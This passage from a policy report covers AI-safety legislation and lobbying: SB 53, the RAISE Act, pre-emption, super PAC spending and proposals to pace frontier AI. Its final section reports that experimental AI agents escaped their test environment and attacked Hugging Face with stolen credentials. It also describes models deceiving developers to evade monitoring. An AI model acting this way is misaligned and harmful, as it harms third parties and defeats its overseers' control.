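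| Risks of models used internally | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state | Trade associations, over trade secrets |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | OpenAI wanted exemptions for smaller developers; trade associations opposed any test based on size |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan |

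The second-to-last change raised the bill's revenue threshold, which went against what the trade associations had asked for in writing. They had argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The last change made the bill stricter.

According to the California Assembly committee's September analysis, the cuts were made "to address opposition concerns". This is good evidence that the opponents as a group had influence, but it doesn't link any particular company to a specific cut. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do to them. He didn't name the companies. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to say who had asked for which changes.

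Wiener's spokesman said that the senator had discussed SB 53 with TechNet, a technology trade association, and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Encode told CalMatters (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*) that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. The office's involvement may have mattered most, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and could veto SB 53 too. The industry also objected less publicly than in 2024. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were raising their objections mostly in Wiener's office.

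On 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name SB 53. A regulator oversees the EU code, but the federal agreements were voluntary, so OpenAI was asking the state to accept a voluntary arrangement in place of a legal duty. The final law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted, letting a state agency accept federal rules as a substitute only if they are at least as strict.

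Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The bill closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal: companies write their own frameworks, and the state punishes companies that break them or mislead the public. It also has the 15-day reporting period that Anthropic had wanted and leaves out contractors. It lacks the third part, which would have made companies liable for a catastrophe that a weak framework helped to cause. Anthropic had warned Newsom in a letter the year before that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 makes companies follow their frameworks but does not require the frameworks to be strong. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

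### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill was stricter than the final SB 53 in several ways. Companies would have had 72 hours to report an incident and faced fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. Officials could have read most of what companies redacted from their published safety plans. The bill would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

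The RAISE Act then went six months without a decision from Governor Kathy Hochul. OpenAI and Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lobbied her to bring the bill into line with SB 53. According to a City & State report quoted by San Francisco Public Press, Hochul then sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with language "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53".

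The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, recovered some of what the bill had lost before Hochul signed it in December. They kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a new state office to oversee developers. But the final law cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of what the legislature had passed, and dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstated the sponsors' success when it credited them with preserving the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions.

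This is stronger evidence of influence than anything in the record on SB 53, because the lobbyists asked for a particular text and Governor Hochul proposed almost exactly that text. She may have had her own reasons, since matching California spared companies a second set of rules and President Trump was threatening to sue states over their AI laws.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

While SB 53 was before the California Legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed non-profits that had criticised the company, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit over its plan to restructure as a for-profit. NBC News counted at least seven recipients, including Encode and the Midas Project.

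Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also wanted documents about SB 53. Calvin accused the company of using an unrelated lawsuit to intimidate the bill's supporters, and said Musk had not funded Encode.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI had good reason to ask who was behind it. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards.

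The brief justifies questions about Encode's links to Musk, but the relevance of SB 53 to a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure is much less clear. The Midas Project had filed no brief in the case, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had talked to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, having to hire lawyers and hand over its contacts gives a small group a reason to hesitate before opposing the company again.

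### Did the companies oppose their own promises?

| Company | Its promise at the time of SB 1047 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Sought large cuts, then gave qualified approval | Supported |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Opposed | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Opposed | No public position |
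| Meta | Its Seoul promise to publish a framework | Opposed | No registered position |
| xAI | Its Seoul promise to publish a framework | Musk in favour | No registered position |

In a press release copied in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, Wiener argued that the bill asked companies to do what they had already committed to. He was right about testing and safety protocols. All five companies had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, which is close to a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. OpenAI's framework at the time also provided for independent audits of its evaluations.

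A company that makes a voluntary promise decides for itself what counts as an intolerable risk, but under SB 1047 a court could have overruled it. The bill also included fines, liability, and duties for cloud companies that no company's safety framework contained. A company could oppose these provisions and still sincerely intend to keep its promise.

SB 53 is a fairer test because it lets each company decide what its framework contains. Of the five, only Anthropic publicly supported it. OpenAI accepted binding rules in Europe, so it can't have objected to every legal duty, but it tried to avoid a separate one in California. Google and Meta registered no position, so they could have been anywhere from content with the bill to privately opposed to it.

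### Good reasons to oppose the bills

A company that takes severe risks seriously could still have thought these bills unwise, partly because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Anthropic spent months drafting its own policy, with its chief executive involved, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. A state agency with less experience might have made a poor practice compulsory. This was a good argument against the early version of SB 1047, under which a new agency would have written guidance for companies to consider. It has little force against SB 53, which lets a company revise its framework whenever it learns something.

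Liability was also a serious worry. A developer can't foresee everything strangers will do with its model, and courts don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack. But Anthropic used the same example to argue that a developer should take reasonable steps to train its model to refuse such requests, since a laptop maker has no similar way to stop the terrorist. This argument seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

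It works less well for open models, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't watch what people do with their copies. Lofgren and Eshoo added that someone in another state could publish a modified model that Californians could download, so the state would lose open research and gain little safety. But nobody can recall an open model, so there is also more reason to test it thoroughly before release.

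OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly convincing. In a post about its 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures could slow innovation without making anyone safer. Filling in fifty sets of forms would waste safety staff's time. But different rules don't always conflict. A company can meet both New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day one by reporting within 72 hours. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but it told California's legislators that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

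### OpenAI's requests in 2026

OpenAI changed its approach after its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and SB 53 did not require a report. On 21 August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) called OpenAI the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law and said the company had once fought it. "Fought" is a strong word for a letter that never mentioned the bill, though OpenAI had tried to limit what California could require of it.

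Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description almost exactly. For models that get round their own developer's controls, OpenAI asked more generally for stronger cybersecurity protections.

On 9 September it also endorsed four California bills, according to Nair (2026). One would require independent assessments of AI risks, and another would set standards for AI auditors. SB 53 had lost its audit requirement almost exactly a year earlier.

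## Federal pre-emption and election money, 2025 and 2026

Congress could override both SB 53 and the RAISE Act through pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It could set a national standard that states may not add to, or it could bar states from regulating AI and set no federal rules itself. The main proposals up to March 2026 would have removed state rules on frontier safety without creating federal ones.

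### The case for one rule and the case against

A company that sells the same model in all fifty states would rather answer to one regulator than comply with many different state laws. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and a company can't know which will pass. OpenAI had also argued, in opposing SB 1047, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle weapons risks. A company may also favor pre-emption because it expects Congress to pass a weaker law, or none.

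The patchwork of state laws on severe AI risks is much smaller than the number of bills suggests. Many of the bills dealt with other subjects, and most bills never pass. Only three states have enacted frontier safety statutes, and New York's largely follows California's.

Critics of pre-emption point out that safety frameworks are binding in the United States because of these statutes. If Congress displaced SB 53 and required nothing itself, a developer's framework would again be voluntary, and the company could drop it.

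Some critics slightly overstate the case when they say this would remove the only enforceable duties. States could probably still sue over deception or harm under older laws, as California did in November, and the EU's rules would still apply. But those older laws help mainly after a company has misled or hurt someone, while SB 53 requires a framework before anything goes wrong.

### From the moratorium to the Great American AI Act

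In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband funding. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Under the House version, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 could not repeal state laws, so it put pressure on the states. According to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, it told the administration to sue states that regulated AI and withhold funds from them. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act that month, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, so their claim that the order "neutered" the states is overstated. But it may have discouraged legislators who didn't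 want to risk a lawsuit or lose federal money.

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress its own recommendations. According to Gallagher, they called for pre-empting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. The recommendations are the clearest example of what the critics feared.

A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have limited pre-emption to three years. A time limit is better than permanent pre-emption because states regain their powers if Congress fails to write a standard. But three years is a long time in this field. In December 2023, OpenAI was just publishing its first Preparedness Framework, and no state had a frontier safety law.

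By September 2026, some politicians who had wanted to limit state AI regulation were discussing safety requirements for AI companies. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz had led the Senate push for the moratorium.

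### Where the companies stood

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state rules on frontier models if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Google asked for federal pre-emption the same month. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

Anthropic opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency standard that could replace state laws. Anthropic therefore also accepted pre-emption, but wanted Congress to write the standard first. xAI appears to have taken no public position.

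### Lobbying in Washington

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The first four rows below come from *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta's total is an estimate based on the quarterly figures in Stan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

| Company | First half of 2026 | Trend |
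| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly double the year before |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly triple the year before |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Meta | About $13 million | Down 15% from the first quarter to the second |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Lobbying spending by the newer AI companies is still lower than that of the older companies but is growing faster.

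The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $37 million since the start of 2024, with roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $2.1 million a month in 2026, up from about $0.8 million a month over the previous two years. The group seems to count some spending that Stan doesn't, since its figures imply about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, while Stan's add up to $4.4 million.

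OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so only part of their lobbying money can have gone on safety rules. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI while asking for stricter laws, so higher spending doesn't mean more opposition to regulation.

### Who paid for the super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest on the industry side, started in August 2025 with a planned $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. The group wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

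Its money came almost entirely from four people. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses official filings, it had raised $75.54 million by 31 March 2026. The table also includes the main gift on the other side, made to a non-profit in the Public First network, which supports stronger safeguards.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
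| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | Company |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million | Company |

The figure for Anthropic comes from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that spend money on AI politics. Gage adds that Amodei and Anthropic researchers gave their own money to Public First's super PACs, on top of the company's $40 million.

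News reports often blur the difference between a company's election spending and its executives' personal donations. *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* (Urwin, 2025) listed OpenAI among the companies funding super PACs, but the $25 million came from its president and his wife. OpenAI's board didn't have to approve their gifts, and Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The distinction matters for judging a company's conduct, even if a legislator facing an attack advertisement may not care about it. Anthropic spent much more company money on elections than OpenAI did.

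Meta also used company money to influence state elections through its own committees, including one for California and another called the American Technology Excellence Project. Federal filings cover only federal elections, so they give a poor picture of this spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) found that both sides of the AI debate were putting money into state races.

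The filings also omit money given to non-profits. Leading the Future claimed that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). The super PAC's filing for the year showed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Some of the other $74 million may have gone to groups like Build American AI, an affiliate that doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed. Public First Action, which is not on the industry's side, is also a non-profit, so neither side's funding is fully disclosed.

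Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors. The total shows how much the industry's money could matter, but it combines money from donors who want opposite laws.

### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* described a nine-candidate Democratic primary and quoted Bores on his "willingness to stand up to the political influence" behind the push for no regulation.

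Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The result is weak evidence that either side's spending decided the race or that voters rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future's target lost, but so did the larger spender, and the winner also supported AI regulation. With nine candidates, many other factors could have determined the outcome.

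The attack may have had more influence on legislators who were watching. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the whole general election, only slightly more than it had spent against Bores. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill now has to consider a possible $8 million campaign against them. Public First's $15 million should make that less frightening, but it also means sponsors may come to depend on money from Anthropic, one of the companies their bills would regulate.

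Many of the advertisements had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Voters who saw these advertisements might have learned nothing about the law the donors wanted.

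### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, puts the House at 256 Democrats to 169 Republicans and the Senate at 55 to 44. It calls AI a newly prominent issue, with candidates in both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

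The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that he thought AI had not decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be right, because people can care about data centres without changing which party they vote for.

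The super PACs' results fit that explanation. Leading the Future backed Republicans in all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists, and all three lost. One was South Carolina's Senate race, where it spent $4.8 million, according to news reports. The Democrats that Public First backed won, and most of its Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

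Gage names twelve candidates, besides Scott Wiener, whom the two networks backed in the general election. Wiener won a safe Democratic seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. Among the other twelve, every Democrat won and every Republican except Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, lost, so party explains these results far better than AI money does.

By Gage's count, groups favouring more safety or tighter control of AI companies spent $44.4 million, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. This contradicts an advocate quoted by Project On Government Oversight, who said that "all of the money" opposed regulation.

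Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the vote had upended Republican plans to pre-empt state laws. Hashim expected Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, in the first few months of 2027. He thought the new bill would include safety standards, mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and narrower pre-emption.

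That forecast may be too hopeful. With 55 senators, Democrats would need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate, and Trump could veto the result. But Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party couldn't wait for the 2028 presidential election.

WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on how companies test and monitor their models. It advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that their promises match what they tell Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice could end up promising less.

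### From transparency to speed limits

Before the elections, Anthropic had started asking for more than transparency. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs were "not enough", although they had seemed to be all that was possible. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

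In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvements in AI so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wanted evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, and he wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace together. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably.

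According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the two companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, to a system of government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

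An advantage of liability is that it doesn't require a new agency that companies could come to influence. But it works badly for the worst risks, because a court can't compensate the dead, and the damages from a large attack might exceed everything the company owns.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation with five elements:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
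3. Evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from taking over its own improvement.
5. The government must be able to pace frontier development more generally.

Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. This was a large change in position for Anthropic, which in 2024 had asked California to limit enforcement that came before any harm.

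Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits, according to an Axios report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI's leaders said companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

### Who would pay and who would gain

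Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests over the public's. For example, a leading company might support expensive rules because it can afford them and new rivals can't. Amodei had acknowledged in September that people accused Anthropic of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down.

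| Part of the plan | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessments and audits | Companies that do little of this now | Auditors, and companies that already do it |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies without such an arrangement | Evaluators, and Anthropic, which already has one |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Companies whose new models speed up research most | Developers close behind them or outside the law's reach |
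| Power to block training or release | Companies with the most capable models | Rivals of a company that the government blocks |

The charge is most convincing for the first two rows. As an invented example, assessments and audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 4% at one with $500 million. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 would protect most start-ups. Anthropic has already paid for some of this work, so a legal requirement would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

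The speed limit, by contrast, would slow the leader more than a follower. Suppose the leader's new model would make its research 30% faster than the old one. In a 75-day wait, the leader then loses about 22 days of progress (0.3 × 75). If a follower's new model adds only 10%, the follower loses about 7 days, and the gap between them shrinks by about 15 days. US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader would notice this.

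Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is weak evidence that it would accept the longer wait proposed for the law. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters' observation that the voluntary wait is far shorter. The law would add another 46 to 76 days per model for Anthropic, but it would also impose the same wait on the rivals that Anthropic fears would overtake it if it slowed down alone.

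Support from other leading companies makes it less likely that the plan would benefit only Anthropic, but all of these companies could gain from a slower and cheaper race among themselves. The antitrust waiver that Amodei had requested for safety work could protect the public or the companies' profits, depending on what it let them agree on and who supervised them.

The opponents also have a financial interest in the outcome, as Amodei does through Anthropic's share price. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the firm founded by Andreessen and Horowitz invests heavily in AI. Companies backed by such investors would save money if Congress passed no safety law. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong.

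Sacks identifies a real risk in the published outline's auditing rules, but his charge doesn't explain why a leading company would ask for a speed limit and a government veto over its own models. The final text could change that assessment. Companies would gain much more than Amodei's outline gives them if they could choose their own evaluators, or if Congress gave them broad pre-emption in exchange for weak audits.

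## When a safety framework becomes law

Large developers' safety frameworks have had legal force in California since 1 January 2026, and Congress has not displaced the state laws. SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be. The state can fine a company that fails to meet these requirements.

### How SB 53 works

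*California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a frontier model, which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total. For example, the law applies if a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations in the first training run and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law also applies once a company begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it covers unreleased models.

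Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must do the following:

1. Publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally.
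2. Comply with that framework.
3. Publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
4. Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
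5. Review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
6. Report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
7. Send the same office a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

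The first duty gives the company a lot of discretion. For example, the company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify how often it must use them or for what. The framework must also explain how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google released its disputed Deep Think update six weeks after the law took effect, and whether the update needed a report depended partly on criteria Google had written.

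The rule on changes doesn't require advance notice. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that fails a certain test, and a new model fails it. The company appears free to drop the test, release the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The public might not learn of the change until after people had started using the model.

SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But the law gives no agency a right to enter a company, test a model or demand the unredacted version. To get more information, the attorney general has to rely on general investigative powers, such as subpoenas.

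Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation and depends on how severe the violation is. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no fine under this clause for failing to do so.

### How much $1 million matters

Early in 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion, projected from its latest sales. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of that, or about 26 minutes of revenue. At that rate, the company would take in about $55 million a day, so holding back a model would cost more than the maximum fine if it reduced revenue by 2% for one day. Anthropic's revenue has probably grown since, which makes the fine an even smaller share of it.

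The state can seek a penalty for each violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a company skipped a required assessment on 20 models and a court counted 20 violations, the maximum penalty would be $20 million, or 0.1% of $20 billion. A suit could also bring internal documents into court and worry investors, which might matter more than the fine to a company about to sell shares.

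The cap is a larger burden on the smallest companies that can be fined. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of revenue, which is 40 times the percentage for Anthropic.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53, and follows it closely. Illinois also has a similar law. Ziosi and colleagues describe both as inspired by SB 53 in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. The EU's AI Act differs more because it gives a regulator its own powers over the companies.

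| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Developers of general-purpose models, with safety duties usually starting at 10^25 operations |
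| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office to oversee developers | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

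For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum penalty is $600 million, or 600 times California's. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and, if a risk is serious enough, order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. California would need a court order to do anything similar.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter prescribes more than SB 53 does. For example, companies must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, go ahead only if the risk is below that level, and in most cases have outsiders evaluate their most capable models.

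Signing is optional, and the companies split when the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025:

- Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it.
- xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.
- Meta signed none of it.

Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show this another way. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI objected to the copyright rules, among others. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI down in Europe.

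Companies had also lobbied while experts were drafting the code. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that model developers had workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had much less access. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act by two years. Mistral then signed the code anyway.

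### Anthropic's second framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the state to enforce, though it could have used the Responsible Scaling Policy it already had when the law passed. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the new document "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary policy.

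When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the scaling policy would remain its voluntary statement of what it thought good practice should be, even where this went beyond the law or differed from it. This is a sensible reason to keep the policy voluntary, since a company experimenting with ambitious rules needs to be able to revise them, and may hesitate to write them if a lawyer could use every missed deadline against it.

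But the same reasoning implies that the law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose two companies both plan to have outside testers attack a model's filters for four weeks before release. One commits to the four weeks in its legal framework, while the other commits only to "test safeguards appropriately". If both release after three weeks, the first has broken the law and can be fined up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied. The second company could still announce the four-week goal in a voluntary policy and get credit for it.

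SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy. Its ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. If Anthropic said it was following its scaling policy and knew that it wasn't, the state could sue over the statement. The attorney general could also try to argue that the scaling policy is itself a framework, because the law defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. That case would be uncertain, because the law requires each large developer to publish "a" framework and Anthropic has named a different document as its own.

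The difference matters most when a company fails to keep a promise. If the scaling policy were Anthropic's legal framework, the state could have examined whether Anthropic violated it by leaving the bioweapon filters off on contractor platforms. Now the state would first have to find a matching promise in the thinner document. However, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to drop the pause in its February rewrite even if the policy had been legally binding, as long as it published the change and its reasons, which it did.

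Gallagher concludes that if Anthropic treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments", the rest of the industry will follow. Two other companies have since moved in that direction. OpenAI named a new, less demanding document as its legal framework in May 2026, and xAI removed the numerical limits from its framework in June. Neither company is known to have cited SB 53 as its reason for making its promises vaguer, and xAI had been criticised for breaking one of the limits before the law took effect. Still, the changes at all three companies reduced the number of specific promises California could enforce.

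### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

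OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported, though it looks like the kind of event that a law on frontier AI should bring to the state's attention. To meet the threshold, the attack has to fit at least one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the law.

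| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Does the attack fit? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury" | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not, because the damage was too small |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No. OpenAI lost control, but without known injuries |
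| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

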